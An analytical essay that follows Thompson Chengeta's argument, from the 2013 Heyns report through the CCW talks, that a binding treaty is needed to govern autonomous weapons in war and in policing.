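# Thompson Chengeta's case for a new treaty on autonomous weapons

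## How autonomous weapons reached the UN, 2013 to 2016

Thompson Chengeta, a professor of international law at Liverpool John Moores University, argues that existing law cannot govern autonomous weapons and that states need a binding treaty that covers them in peacetime as well as war. In *Is the Convention on Conventional Weapons the appropriate framework* (2022), he also doubts that the UN forum now handling the subject can produce one. The forum works under a convention on the conduct of war, but the 2013 report that started the discussion came from a human rights expert and also dealt with policing.

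An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The definition depends on whether a person or a machine performs the weapon's critical functions, which are selecting a target and applying force to it. In 2013, Christof Heyns was the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, an independent expert reporting to the Human Rights Council. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) pointed out that Human Rights Watch, which wanted a ban, shared this definition with the US Department of Defense, which had just written rules for developing such weapons. The definition has barely changed since, and allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (2026) uses nearly the same words.

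A remotely piloted drone also keeps the attacker far from the target, but a person at a screen decides what to hit. In July 2026, a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Rosenquist (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Are a Global Threat to Civilians and Require International Cooperation*, relays the New York Times's account of what Ukrainian investigators and experts found in the wreckage. The operators had programmed the drone to fly to the area, and an onboard AI system reportedly picked the object to attack. If a pilot watching through the camera had chosen the petrol station, the deaths would have been the same, but a person would have made the final choice.

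Some weapons fall in between, because a person supervises them and can override them. Heyns counted these as autonomous too if the supervisor could not override them in practice, since a machine's decisions may take nanoseconds and rest on information the supervisor cannot access. He thought that nobody had yet deployed a robot with full lethal autonomy, but his list of existing systems included Israel's Harpy, a "fire-and-forget" weapon that detects and destroys radar emitters. The definition, read literally, covers the Harpy. The category's boundaries were unclear from the start, and Chengeta concedes that states have never agreed on a definition.

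### Which law governs which killing

Chengeta works with three bodies of international law, which are easiest to tell apart by asking which governs a given strike.

The main body of law on a battlefield is international humanitarian law, which governs how parties to an armed conflict may fight. It forbids attacks on civilians (the rule of distinction) and attacks on lawful targets when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage (the rule of proportionality). Human rights law still applies in wartime, but the International Court of Justice has held that humanitarian law then determines which killings count as arbitrary.

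In a police operation there is no armed conflict, so humanitarian law does not apply and human rights law, which is much stricter, applies in full. Officers may kill only as a last resort, to protect life against an imminent threat. In the view of the International Committee of the Red Cross, the other side in a war may target a man because his continuing role in an armed group is to fight. Police who find the same man in a peaceful city must try to arrest him, unless he is about to kill someone.

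The hardest case is a strike across a border outside any war, for example on a suspected terrorist in a country at peace. Human rights law governs the killing, and jus ad bellum, the law on when one state may use force against another, governs the intrusion. The UN Charter forbids the intrusion unless the other state consents, the attacker is lawfully defending itself, or the Security Council has authorised the action. States have a motive to describe such a strike as part of a worldwide armed conflict, because humanitarian law, which is more permissive, would then apply. Heyns, Akande, Chengeta and colleagues argued against this description in *The Right to Life and the International Law Framework*, their written evidence to the British parliament. They wrote that an armed conflict with a non-state group requires organised parties and protracted violence, and that a single drone strike would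 very rarely amount to one.

In a 2016 journal article, *The International Law Framework Regulating the Use of Armed Drones*, the same four lawyers, Heyns, Akande and colleagues, set out the general rule that a strike is lawful only if it satisfies every body of law that applies to it. A valid claim of self-defence may excuse crossing the border, but it does not excuse killing someone whom human rights law protects. The consent of the state where he lives does not excuse it either, because the right to life belongs to him. The article concerns drones, but its reasoning does not depend on the weapon having a pilot. It follows that new rules on autonomous weapons that applied only in armed conflict would not change the law on either the police operation or the peacetime cross-border strike.

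### The Heyns report

Heyns, a law professor at the University of Pretoria, described his 2013 report as a call for a pause. He called the weapons "lethal autonomous robotics"; the term in later UN papers is "lethal autonomous weapon systems".

Heyns's legal doubts concerned judgement more than accuracy. A robot would have trouble recognising that a soldier is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. It would have more trouble in a civil war, where often only a person's conduct shows whether he is a fighter. Proportionality would be even harder to apply, because lawyers explain that rule through ideas such as "common sense", "good faith" and the reasonable military commander, and nobody knew whether a programmer could turn those into code. But Heyns granted that robots do not act from panic or revenge, and that a robot can wait until someone fires at it, where a frightened soldier might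 shoot first. He accepted that a weapon which only returns fire on a conventional battlefield might comply with the law, though one that has to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes might not.

Heyns was similarly careful about accountability. A robot cannot be held responsible for a killing, so he asked which humans could be. A commander is liable for a subordinate's crime if he knew or should have known of it and failed to act, but Heyns wondered whether commanders would understand the programming well enough for that test to work. Makers and programmers are numerous, perhaps none of them understands the whole machine, and victims would have to sue them in a foreign country. If none of these people could suitably be held responsible, there would be an accountability gap. Heyns treated the gap as a risk to investigate rather than an established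 fact, but he thought that a weapon that created one should count as unlawful in itself. He also listed ways to close it: assigning responsibility before deployment, recording every lethal operation and reviewing the footage, or splitting responsibility among several people.

Better engineering cannot answer the ethical objection. Even if autonomous weapons obeyed humanitarian law and saved lives on balance, it might still be wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill. Heyns extended this worry to enemy fighters, whom the law of war allows soldiers to attack. He called it an overriding consideration because, if the practice is inherently wrong, nothing else can justify it. His support for that premise was weaker than his legal analysis. He cited the Martens Clause, an old provision of the law of war that appeals to humanity and public conscience, and the philosopher Peter Asaro's argument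 that humanitarian law implicitly requires a human decision to kill. He also cited the strength of people's intuitive reactions, but his case gives readers who do not share the intuition little reason to change their minds.

The report also raised two concerns beyond the battlefield. The first was that states might go to war more readily if they risked no soldiers, which is a matter for jus ad bellum, the law on resorting to force. The second was that military technology spreads. Armed drones had already spread beyond recognised war zones, and Heyns expected that governments could use autonomous weapons to suppress demonstrations, terrorise their own populations or fight "wars" on drugs. Human rights rules, which are stricter, would be harder for a machine to meet in those settings. Heyns gave four paragraphs to such peacetime use by states and twelve to armed conflict, and Chengeta later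 relied a good deal on those four.

Heyns's recommendations were modest compared with what followed. He asked every state to declare a national moratorium on testing, producing, transferring, deploying and using the weapons until an international framework for them existed. He asked the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene a panel of specialists in law, robotics, military operations, ethics and other fields, to report within a year on questions including whether existing law was adequate. He also urged states to be more open about the reviews that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires to check whether new weapons are lawful. He did not ask for a binding treaty or a permanent ban.

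Heyns presented the report in Geneva on 30 May 2013. Article 36, a campaign group named after the weapons-review rule, reported in *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* that states had never before discussed fully autonomous weapons in an international forum. Twenty states spoke, including China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

### From the Human Rights Council to the CCW

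The subject soon moved beyond the human rights bodies. Angela Kane, then the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, recalls in Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) that she pressed governments to move the discussion from the General Assembly's human rights committee to its disarmament committee, where she felt it "clearly belonged". Sixteen countries there supported taking it up under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and later in 2013 the parties to that convention agreed to hold a meeting of experts. Kane connects these steps with a separate report by Heyns on armed drones. Chengeta credits the robotics report, which seems more likely, since the parties took up autonomous weapons, not drones.

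The CCW dates from 1980 and restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The convention itself contains general provisions, and five protocols set the rules for particular weapons: fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. States choose which protocols to accept. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, a list kept by the UN's disarmament office, showed 128 parties to the convention in March 2025, of which 117 had accepted the protocol on incendiary weapons and 99 the one on explosive remnants. This structure lets the parties add a protocol on autonomous weapons without rewriting the rest. There is also a precedent for acting early, since the parties outlawed blinding lasers before anyone had fully developed them.

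Adding a protocol requires consensus, however, so a single state can block a text by objecting. The General Assembly decides by majority. According to Kane, this difference was "clearly important" to governments when they chose the forum. A state with an advanced weapons programme would have reason to prefer a forum where other states could not outvote it.

Three informal meetings followed in Geneva. Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016), a report by a coalition of non-governmental organisations that seeks a ban, put attendance at 87 states in May 2014, 90 in April 2015 and 94 in April 2016. This was high for informal talks, and included some states outside the convention. At the first meeting, few governments had a policy on autonomous weapons. At the second, Kane noted, no state admitted to pursuing fully autonomous weapons, and only Israel and the United States said explicitly that they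 were keeping the option open. By the third, 14 states wanted a pre-emptive ban, while the United States argued that more autonomy could make attacks more precise and spare civilians. Delegates had also begun to argue over how to describe the human role. Many spoke of "meaningful human control", but the United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment".

The 2016 meeting could recommend further work if it reached consensus, and it recommended creating a formal body. That December, the CCW's Fifth Review Conference set up the Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons (the expert group). According to UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW*, the group's task was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options" in the context of the convention's objectives and purposes. Its mandate did not include negotiating a treaty. The group's first session was cancelled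 because of unpaid contributions from member states, and it did not meet until November 2017.

Chengeta seems to overstate the similarity in writing that the expert group fulfilled Heyns's recommendation of a panel. Heyns wanted a human rights official to convene independent specialists, who would report within a year on whether the law was adequate in both war and peace. The states instead set up ongoing talks among governments, under a convention on armed conflict, in which each party held a veto.

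### Chengeta's own part

Heyns thanked Chengeta and three others for their help in writing the 2013 report. He also supervised Chengeta's doctoral thesis at Pretoria, *The challenges of increased autonomy in weapon systems* (2015), which examines weapons without meaningful human control in armed conflict and peacetime. Chengeta's master's thesis at Harvard covered the elements that define such control. He then held a European Research Council fellowship at the University of Southampton, where he led the work on autonomous weapons within a project on the ethics of drone violence.

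Chengeta was a Reader in Law at Liverpool John Moores University by the time he published his critique of the CCW. He became a professor there in 2024, according to *Thompson Chengeta*, a profile from the Centre for Human Rights in Pretoria. He still held that post in June 2026, when UNODA's *Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026) listed him as a member of the board, which advises the UN Secretary-General.

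His other affiliations are harder to date. *GC REAIM Commissioner*, a biography from about 2025 on the website of the Dutch research institute HCSS, lists him as a current legal expert for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which scholars founded to promote a ban. It describes him as a former member of the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of independent experts that worked alongside the CCW talks, but the Pretoria profile lists that membership as current. The biography also names him as Africa lead and spokesperson for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so he writes about the treaty as a scholar who also campaigns for it.

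## What existing law lacks and what a treaty would add, 2016 to 2020

After his doctorate, Chengeta worked through the legal questions that Heyns had raised in 2013. In 2016 and 2017 he published articles on weapons reviews, policing, legal responsibility, human control and dignity, and in 2019 he published a paper on whether existing law was adequate. He wrote in 2022 that only a treaty could resolve the problem, and referred readers to the 2019 paper for the reasons.

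In his thesis, *The challenges of increased autonomy in weapon systems*, Chengeta calls a weapon autonomous only if it lacks "meaningful human control", so his case covers fewer weapons than the usual definition would. He finds four gaps in the law on these weapons, and each suggests a rule that a treaty could contain.

### Weapons reviews

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, each state reviews its own new weapons. Chengeta (2017) wrote in *Are Autonomous Weapon Systems the Subject of Article 36* that very few states had procedures for these reviews, and named six: the United States, Norway, Belgium, Sweden, Australia and the Netherlands.

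Chengeta's main objection to weapons reviews would stand even if every state held them. A reviewer compares the weapon with existing rules, and so cannot identify a problem that those rules do not cover. After the expert group agreed in August 2019 that reviews were a useful tool, Chengeta replied in *Ethical standards as gap-fillers in the legal governance of autonomous weapon systems*: "That which is inadequate cannot be an effective yardstick."

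Two existing rules matter most here. One forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, because nobody can aim them at a specific military target or limit their effects. The other forbids weapons that cause suffering with no military purpose. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt had argued that autonomy has no direct bearing on either rule. On its face, this is right, since a bullet does the same damage whoever or whatever aims the rifle. Chengeta answers that these rules have always depended on a second set of rules, which bind the person holding the weapon. A sniper with a lawful rifle could shoot an enemy limb by limb and leave him to bleed, and preventing this depends on the sniper's restraint. If a machine does the shooting, reviewers should therefore assess the machine and its ammunition together.

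Chengeta also made the bolder claim that a system without meaningful human control is not a weapon, because states define a weapon as something that someone uses. A machine that chooses whom to kill is doing a soldier's job, so he called it a "robo-combatant". But it could not be a lawful combatant either, because the law requires combatants to be humans of sound mind and legal age who can take responsibility for their actions. Obeying the rules of war would not make the machine lawful, just as recruiting a child soldier is illegal even if the child obeys every rule.

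Chengeta's claim that the least controlled machines are not weapons hurts his case more than it helps. He concludes that Article 36 should not apply to them, which would exempt them from review. Anti-personnel mines are also a problem for the claim, since they kill without anyone deciding to at that moment, and states have always treated them as weapons. His argument that reviewers lack a rule they need doesn't depend on this claim. By 2020 he had specified that rule as a minimum standard of human control, which would let a state pass or fail a design.

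### Judgement in war and in policing

An attacker in war must judge proportionality and take precautions, such as checking the target and calling off the attack if circumstances change. Chengeta (2020) argues in *A Critique of the Canberra Guiding Principles on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* that existing law reserves both tasks for humans, because they involve value judgements that machines cannot make.

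He says that humans must make these assessments "continuously", so a single judgement at launch is not enough. A commander may judge an attack proportionate before launching a weapon, but if the weapon then searches for six hours while civilians move in and out of the area, nobody makes that judgement again. Chengeta considers a design that prevents the operator from reassessing the attack unlawful under existing law.

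*The challenges of increased autonomy in weapon systems* had also taken up Heyns's doubt about turning the law's terms into code. That argument weakens as the technology improves, unlike the argument that the law's commands are addressed to people. But the second argument does not settle how long before the strike a person must make the judgement.

Chengeta (2016), in *Can robcop serve and protect within the confines of law enforcement rules*, examined the use of autonomous weapons by police, who may kill only as a last resort. According to Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), a machine following that rule would have to read a person's tone of voice and expression, and try to calm them before using force. The person might not know how to behave in front of a robot, and the robot might mistake their fear for a threat. Better sensors might help a machine read people, but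 one that cannot negotiate would still have fewer options to try before using lethal force.

The matching treaty rule would require humans to stay in control of the critical functions wherever anyone uses force. Human Rights Watch would apply this requirement to the "use of force" so that it covers policing as well as war.

### Legal responsibility

Heyns had treated the accountability gap as a risk to investigate. Chengeta (2016), in *Accountability gap*, examined the modes of responsibility in international law. In 2020 he summarised his finding that an individual, commander or state can be responsible for everything a weapon does, in civil or criminal cases, only if they had a certain level of control over it, and that without this control there is an accountability gap.

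Heyns had listed split responsibility as one way to close the gap, and others had suggested adapting the rules on commanders to cover machines. Chengeta dismisses both in his thesis as "faulty and unworkable". The problem with adapting the rules on commanders is fairly clear, since they depend on a subordinate committing a crime, which a machine cannot do.

Not everyone accepts that there is an accountability gap. The chapter *Accountability*, in the book *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict*, rejects the idea that autonomy would create one that would leave the law without force. The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller compares the mistakes of autonomous weapons with those of human soldiers. The comparison is a good one, because a soldier who honestly mistakes a farmer for a fighter will usually not have committed a war crime either. *Countering the humans vs AWS narrative and the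 inevitable accountability gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller, ties the gap to people's lack of control over targeting. This suggests a difference between the two cases, since investigators can question a soldier to decide whether a mistake was honest, while the operator of an autonomous weapon may never have known that the target existed.

Chengeta's claim of an accountability gap is least convincing for states. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and it could hardly avoid that responsibility by showing that none of its soldiers controlled the weapon. Victims could still seek compensation from the state, so the gap is mainly in criminal law. Chengeta would still consider this gap serious, because he counts prosecuting those responsible as part of the victims' right to a remedy.

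The proposed treaty rule would ban designs that leave no human with enough control to be responsible. In 2020, Chengeta suggested wording it to say that responsibility "should not be delegated to machines". Peter Lee and colleagues, known as the Canberra Group, had written that such delegation was impossible because machines cannot make legal or ethical choices. Chengeta replied that people can wrongly give a task to something incapable of doing it.

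### Dignity and ubuntu

None of these gaps explains what would be wrong with a machine that obeyed every rule. Heyns had relied largely on intuition here. In *Dignity, ubuntu, humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate* (2016), Chengeta tried to supply an argument from ubuntu, an African philosophy whose name means roughly "humanity". It holds that a person is a person through other people. The Zimbabwean author J.W.T. Samkange, who published the first book on ubuntu in 1980, wrote that people affirm their own humanity by recognising that of others.

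Chengeta applies this to enemies too. He argues that they have equal worth and are owed compassion, and that nobody may treat them like vermin by unleashing "some kind of mechanised pesticide" on them. Because a machine cannot recognise anyone's humanity, he concludes that letting it decide who dies is an affront to dignity. In the same article, he says it was hard to call the technology's use either ethical or unethical while it was still undeveloped. He seems to have been surer of the principle than of how it would apply to a particular weapon.

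Chengeta answers critics who had called humanity too vague a notion to use in law by pointing out that lawyers already use it. South Africa's interim constitution mentioned ubuntu, the country's courts have relied on it, and the rule against killing a soldier who surrenders comes from the same idea of humanity. A harder objection is that an artillery crew firing at a map reference doesn't recognise anyone's humanity either. If that is lawful, Chengeta has to show why an autonomous weapon should be treated differently.

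Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, offer a more concrete version that holds even if machines follow the rules better than people do. They value the human capacity to go beyond what the law requires. For example, a soldier who may lawfully shoot a sleeping enemy can decide not to. This explains what would be lost if machines replaced soldiers in close combat, but it explains less about artillery.

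A weapons reviewer has no test for ethical concerns, so Chengeta wanted to identify ethical standards and codify them as legal principles. Human Rights Watch's proposed treaty contains one such rule, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ban goes further than a duty of control because it would apply even to closely supervised weapons.

### The Canberra principles

To get around the deadlock at the UN, the Canberra Group proposed guiding principles for developing and using autonomous weapons, and took no position on whether anyone should have them. Its model was the Montreux Document, in which states had described the law on private military companies without endorsing their use. Chengeta thought the effort commendable but argued that the model did not fit. Rules for private soldiers make sense because they can obey the law of war, whatever one thinks of hiring them. But if a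 weapon is unlawful by its nature, no rule can make its use lawful. He therefore concluded that the legality of autonomous weapons had to be settled before the rules on their use, or at least at the same time.

The history of landmines suggests that this is too strict, because rules on use did not have to wait for a decision on a ban. In 1996 the parties to the CCW tightened the rules on using mines, and a year later separate negotiations produced a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. But the example also supports Chengeta's concern, since many governments evidently thought the rules on use were not enough.

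His criticism is stronger when he applies it to particular principles. The Canberra Group wrote that autonomous weapons must be designed to be able to carry out the commander's intent. Chengeta asked what should happen to weapons designed otherwise, since a state might build them. The principles had no provision for banning such weapons.

The group also wrote that the right amount of control depends on context. Chengeta accepted this for only one of the two kinds of control distinguished by the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons. He agreed that control in use, which is what operators do with a particular weapon on a given occasion, can vary. A weapon that attacks ships in an empty stretch of ocean may need less supervision than one in a city. Control by design is what the weapon allows its operators to do. He wanted a fixed minimum of it for the critical functions,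 because commanders cannot exercise control that the design does not allow.

An example from Chengeta's article on weapons reviews shows how the minimum would work. A robot uses facial recognition to find and kill a particular man. Chengeta argues that once the robot is on its way, the man's death is inevitable, even if he decides to give up fighting. Suppose the robot can search for three days, and its makers left out a radio link because an enemy could jam it. The commander can still exercise a lot of control in use by choosing a man who is a lawful target on the day of launch, confining the search to an uninhabited valley and fitting a small explosive charge. But if the man surrenders on the second day, nobody can call the robot off. The fault is in the design, so the robot fails the minimum however carefully the commander uses it.

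A reviewer applying today's rules might well approve the same robot, because it aims at one lawful target and its charge causes no needless suffering. Chengeta would object that the law forbids weapons that make death inevitable, but states developed that rule for weapons like poison and exploding bullets, and it concerns wounds that nobody could survive. Applying it to the certainty of being hit is a stretch. Many missiles also cannot be recalled, but they usually strike within minutes of a person's decision. The robot differs because of the three days, and the existing tests for weapons do not cover time.

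Chengeta has not settled where the minimum for human control lies. He made one attempt in *Defining the Emerging Notion of "Meaningful Human Control" in Weapon Systems* (2017). In the article on weapons reviews, he wrote that control is never meaningful if a machine decides to use lethal force "with no human being giving consideration in real time". Read strictly, this rules out every weapon that selects and attacks people without further human intervention. By 2020 he was describing the minimum in terms of technical limits on what a weapon can do. A treaty based on that version would be quite different, because it might permit a robot that picks its own target as long as an operator can watch and cancel.

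### The treaty he points to

Chengeta did not draft a treaty in 2020. He pointed to the model published by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which he said would ban the weapons that the Canberra Group wanted to avoid. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) gives the core of the idea: a treaty should ensure meaningful human control over the use of force and ban weapons that operate without it. Human Rights Watch co-founded the Campaign, and its 2025 report sets out the fullest version, which has three parts:

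- a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force, to guide the reading of everything else and close loopholes;
- prohibitions on developing, producing or using autonomous weapons that lack such control or that target people;
- positive obligations, which are duties to do something, to keep all other autonomous weapons under control.

The positive obligations are the most practical part. Human Rights Watch would require that operators understand how the system works and can intervene, and that the system be predictable. Other rules would limit the types of target and the area and duration of an attack. The facial-recognition robot would break most of these rules and would also fall under the ban on targeting people.

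All of this wording is Human Rights Watch's. Chengeta doesn't use the term "positive obligation" in his own critique. He praises the Campaign's model for including "useful elements in the lawful use of autonomy", and he writes that "humans should maintain control of the critical functions". The second phrase amounts to a positive obligation, but he presents it as a consequence of existing law. He seems to endorse the idea and leave the details to the Campaign. He doesn't say in the critique whether he would also ban supervised weapons that target people.

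Chengeta put more weight on a ban in 2018 than in 2020. University of Pretoria's *South Africa should lead effort to ban slaughterbots* (2018) reports an opinion piece in which he urged South Africa to join Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Uganda and Zimbabwe in seeking a ban, and called for national legislation. In 2020, he complained of "banphobia" in Geneva and argued that people who want a ban, regulation or a binding treaty all "seek the same thing". He wrote that nobody wants to outlaw autonomy as such, only unbridled autonomy in the critical functions, and that the distinction between a ban and regulation is therefore artificial.

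The distinction between prohibiting weapons and regulating their use is artificial in the Campaign's model, which contains both, but not in general. Chengeta himself relied on it when he objected that the Canberra Group had offered rules on use without saying which weapons were prohibited. A state could accept strict rules on supervision and still refuse to give up any particular weapon, which would matter a great deal in a negotiation.

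### The reply that existing law is enough

Several states with advanced armed forces say that no treaty is needed. Russia told the expert group in 2021 that it considered existing regulation sufficient, because humanitarian law applies to all weapons. The United Kingdom said that humanitarian law and its present rules on developing, buying and using weapons could cover new capabilities. Chengeta reports both statements and groups the United States, Israel and Australia with these two states.

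The American lawyer Charles Trumbull (2020) argues at greater length in *Autonomous Weapons* that humanitarian law doesn't prohibit these weapons as a category, and that states can apply its rules on weapons development, targeting and accountability to them. He also sets out why most major military powers oppose new rules. They hope for more precise attacks, and they point out that the technology changes quickly and that private companies develop much of it for civilian purposes, so a ban would be hard to verify.

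Trumbull's reply is better than Chengeta allows in his critique, because it starts from the same premise, that the law places its duties on humans, who cannot delegate them to machines. Trumbull also concedes that technology is outpacing the law and that autonomy will challenge how lawyers understand its core rules, but he thinks states can meet the challenge by interpreting existing rules. On this view, a commander who knows what the weapon is likely to do can make the required judgement before launching it, whereas Chengeta wants someone to be able to make it until the weapon strikes.

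Chengeta writes that designs which shut the operator out "stand prohibited by law", but in the same critique he writes that existing law cannot adequately govern autonomous weapons. These claims are in tension, because if the worst designs are already illegal, Russia and Britain can agree with him and still question the need for a treaty.

Existing law can prohibit some autonomous weapons and still be inadequate, because its rules can fail to settle particular cases. Schmitt and Chengeta read the same treaties and reach opposite conclusions about whether autonomy can make a weapon unlawful. Each state reviews its own weapons, so each can adopt the reading that suits it. An agreed minimum level of human control would give all states the same test. The International Committee of the Red Cross made a similar argument in 2021, in a passage that Chengeta quotes, saying that new rules were needed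 "to clarify and specify how IHL applies".

This works for weapons reviews and judgements in war, and partly for responsibility, but not for dignity, where Chengeta is asking for a new rule and has to persuade states to accept the value behind it. It also carries a diplomatic risk, because a state that refuses the treaty could say that the campaign for one proves its weapons are lawful in the meantime.

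The larger problem is that an agreed minimum has to be precise. *A Meaningful Floor for Meaningful Human Control* notes that the principle is so popular that some people think it already binds all states as customary law, but that there is no consensus on what it means. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* likewise finds no clear and enforceable standard. A treaty that required only "meaningful human control" would leave each state's reviewers to decide what was meaningful, much as they now decide what is lawful. To do what Chengeta wants, it would have to require something like an operator being able to see what the weapon is about to attack and having time to stop it.

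## Why he doubts the CCW can produce the treaty, 2018 to 2022

Chengeta came to doubt that the CCW was the right place to negotiate that minimum. He complained in 2018 that its talks were too slow. In 2021 he argued that its consensus rule made a treaty unlikely, and in 2022 that its rules apply only to armed conflict. These problems are separate, since states could agree quickly and unanimously on a treaty that still did not cover police use of autonomous weapons.

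### Slow talks

In *South Africa should lead effort to ban killer robots* (Mail & Guardian, 2018), Chengeta wrote that "the diplomatic process is moving too slowly" while governments and companies invested in weapons with less and less human control. That week the expert group was meeting for only the second time, though governments had been discussing the subject in Geneva since 2014. Twenty-two countries had called for a ban, and he thought states could conclude a treaty by the end of 2019 with enough political pressure.

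The CCW talks did not come close to meeting Chengeta's timetable. The timetable had some precedent, because states had negotiated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines in about a year. But those states had agreed on a ban before they started, while the CCW talks included governments that wanted no treaty. That disagreement slowed the talks, so their slowness alone is a weak reason to change forum. At this point Chengeta wanted South Africa to win over other countries, and was not yet asking for a change of forum.

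### The consensus rule

Three years later, in *Autonomous Armed Drones and the Challenges to Multilateral Consensus on Value-Based Regulation*, Chengeta looked for the cause of the delay. Many objections to autonomous weapons rest on values such as dignity, and states disagree about what those values require. Argentina asked in 2019 whether the principles of humanity and public conscience should affect regulation at all, and Australia said it interpreted them narrowly. People who think a machine must never decide to kill also cannot easily compromise with people who would accept such decisions if they saved lives. One state's objection can block a CCW text, so a rule that depends on a contested value has little chance of being adopted.

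Chengeta also concluded that power politics and national security largely explain the deadlock, and that these interests influence which ethical view a state takes. The United States, China and Russia are competing for an advantage in military AI, while some weaker states feel that foreign drones have violated their territory. *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) gives the military value of autonomy as a reason it is hard to regulate in the CCW.

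When Chengeta summarised his chapter a year later, he mentioned only the contested values, but the claim about interests matters more. Governments that disagreed only about ethics might eventually be persuaded to agree, but argument is unlikely to persuade a government that expects to need the weapon.

Chengeta had seen the effect of the consensus rule in August 2019. Most states in the expert group wanted to make "meaningful human control" a guiding principle. The United States objected, and the final report used "human–machine interaction" instead. As Chengeta points out, nobody had asked to leave out the American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the report could have included both.

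He also reports that the United States and Russia blocked any recommendation to negotiate a treaty. He accepts that they may refuse to join one, but objects to their being able to stop other states from making one. This overstates their power a little, because the veto applies only inside the CCW, and the other states could have negotiated a treaty outside it, as they had over landmines.

The CCW's Sixth Review Conference, held from 13 to 17 December 2021, went much as he had predicted. According to Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), the expert group had met the week before and failed to agree on any recommendations. Most parties at the conference wanted a binding treaty, but Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed one. The parties told the expert group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", which did little more than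 let the talks continue. At the group's next meeting, in March 2022, Russia refused to adopt the agenda, and the group spent two of the five days on procedure.

### A convention on war

Chengeta finished his chapter on the CCW soon after that conference. In it he raises a problem that would remain even if every state agreed, and he begins with the situations in which states might use autonomous weapons.

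The first is war, where Chengeta thinks the CCW is suitable. A UN panel reported in 2021 that weapons including the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, had "hunted down" fighters in Libya without needing a data link to an operator. The drone's maker replied that autonomous technology was "not there yet". Chengeta writes that the CCW could produce a comprehensive law if such weapons raised concerns only in war. He means that it would have the legal scope, since he had already argued that its members were unlikely to agree.

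The second is counterterrorism outside any war, where Chengeta expects states to use autonomous weapons as they have used armed drones. Some scholars want a new branch of law for such strikes, jus ad vim, to cover "the just use of force short of war". He thinks this new branch would encourage states to treat the whole world as a battlefield. The third is policing, including controlling demonstrations.

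Chengeta then turns to Article 1 of the CCW, which sets the convention's scope. The convention and its protocols apply only to the armed conflicts that the Geneva Conventions define. The amended protocol on mines explicitly excludes riots and "isolated and sporadic acts of violence". A new protocol with the same scope would govern the use of an autonomous weapon on a battlefield but not its use by the police.

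Some governments wanted the CCW to stay focused on international humanitarian law (IHL). At the expert group's session in December 2021, Israel called the CCW "an IHL-focused framework" and asked for the words "international human rights law" to be removed from the draft report. India refused to accept them anywhere in the text and said that delegates could go on discussing the matter "till the cows go home". Russia had already asked the group to discuss only military systems. But Australia's delegates accepted that human rights law applies in some circumstances, according to an article by Chengeta and Gift Manyatera in the Midlands State University Law Review (2026).

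Chengeta argues that a wartime ban on autonomous weapons would not automatically bind the police, and he uses tear gas as an example. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids states to use riot control agents such as tear gas "as a method of warfare" but allows them for law enforcement.

A treaty with the wide scope he asks for would force states to decide what the police may do, but the Chemical Weapons Convention shows that they might not choose strict rules. That convention applies in peacetime as well as war, and its negotiators wrote in an exception for the police. States could write a similar exception into a comprehensive treaty on autonomous weapons, for instance by letting police robots fire tear gas or stun devices without a person choosing the target.

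Chengeta writes that the CCW has never produced rules that apply in both war and peace, which is wrong as worded. Protocol V, which the parties adopted in 2003, deals with unexploded and abandoned munitions, and Human Rights Watch describes its purpose as "providing post-conflict measures". It requires a state to clear these munitions from its territory after the fighting ends, which may take years of work in peacetime. But these duties cover only what a war has left behind, not how police use weapons. Chengeta's argument needs only the narrower claim that no protocol regulates force outside war, which is still true.

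Article 1 is also more flexible than he suggests. The parties amended it in 2001 to cover civil wars. The amendment excluded riots but allowed later protocols to modify their own scope. A protocol on autonomous weapons could therefore apply more widely than earlier ones, for the states that have accepted the amendment. The main obstacle is political, because the parties would still have to agree.

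Chengeta concludes that, "unless adjusted", the CCW cannot produce a law that governs autonomous weapons in all circumstances. Such an adjustment is possible but unlikely, because it would need the consent of India and Israel, which would not accept even a mention of human rights law in a report.

### Who a war-only treaty would leave out

Chengeta also sees the treaty's scope as a matter of racial justice. He cites criticism of racial profiling and excessive force by US police from the UN committee that monitors the convention against racial discrimination, and UN findings that cross-border counterterrorism strikes disproportionately affect civilians in Muslim communities. If states use autonomous weapons for the same purposes, he argues, the same people will suffer most. A treaty that covered only war would leave out the uses most likely to harm them, which he calls a "colour-blind approach".

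In *Autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter for the London institute Chatham House, Chengeta (2022) connects this to the accountability gap. He asks what would have happened if a machine had killed George Floyd, the Black man whom a Minneapolis police officer murdered in 2020. The public could see the officer kill him. If a machine had killed him, the authorities could have blamed a malfunction, and it would have been harder to show that racism played a part. He proposes that a weapon should be unlawful in itself if its development or use conflicts with the right to non-discrimination.

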